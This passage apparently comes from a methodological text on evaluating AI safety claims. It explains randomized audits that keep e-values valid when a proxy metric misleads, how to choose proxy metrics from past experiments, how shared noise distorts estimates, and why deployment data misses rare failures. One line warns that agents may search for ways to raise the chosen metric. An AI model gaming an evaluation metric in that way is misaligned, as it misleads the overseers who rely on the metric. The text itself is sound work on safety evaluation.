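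2. If it audits the candidate, it records (1 − γ)E.
3. If it skips the audit, it records F.

The recorded number is a valid e-value for the target, even if the metric is misleading. When F is above γ, the team skips the audit with probability γ/F, so the skipped cases contribute F × γ/F = γ to the average. When F is at most γ, they contribute at most γ. If the candidate does not improve the target, E averages at most 1, so the audited cases add at most 1 − γ. The total average is therefore at most 1, so e-BH can control the FDR for safety.

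With γ = 0.5 and the running example's e-value as F, the team would audit about 210 of the 2,000 candidates. A poor metric would waste audits and miss real improvements, but the guarantee on false discoveries would still hold. The method has worked in simulations and gene experiments, but it still needs an audit that measures safety correctly.

Past experiments can help a team choose a better metric. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, studied 307 tests of a recommendation system that measured both short-term metrics and the long-term outcome. They define a metric's quality as

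correlation of true effects / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the metric's true effects)

A larger sample reduces the noise in a metric but doesn't bring its true effects closer to the target. The best metric therefore depends on the sample size, because low noise matters more in small experiments and true effects that match the target matter more in large ones.

Estimating that correlation is difficult when effects are small. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, 2024) shows that the raw relationship between measured effects can be highly biased. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* finds that shared noise can make a bad proxy look better than a good one. In the running example, if two metrics scored the same answers and their noise had a correlation of 0.5, their measured gains would have a correlation of about 0.35 even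 if their true effects were unrelated. Scoring the two metrics on separate prompts and separate model runs, including for the baseline, avoids this spurious correlation.

Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that new experiments resemble past ones. This assumption may not hold once agents start searching for ways to raise the chosen metric.

Deployment outcomes reflect safety more directly than any benchmark. A gradual release can reveal common failures such as sycophancy, but it is much less useful for finding rare ones. If a team audits 3,000 real conversations and finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures per million conversations. Waiting for deployment data is not an acceptable test for a failure that could be catastrophic even once.
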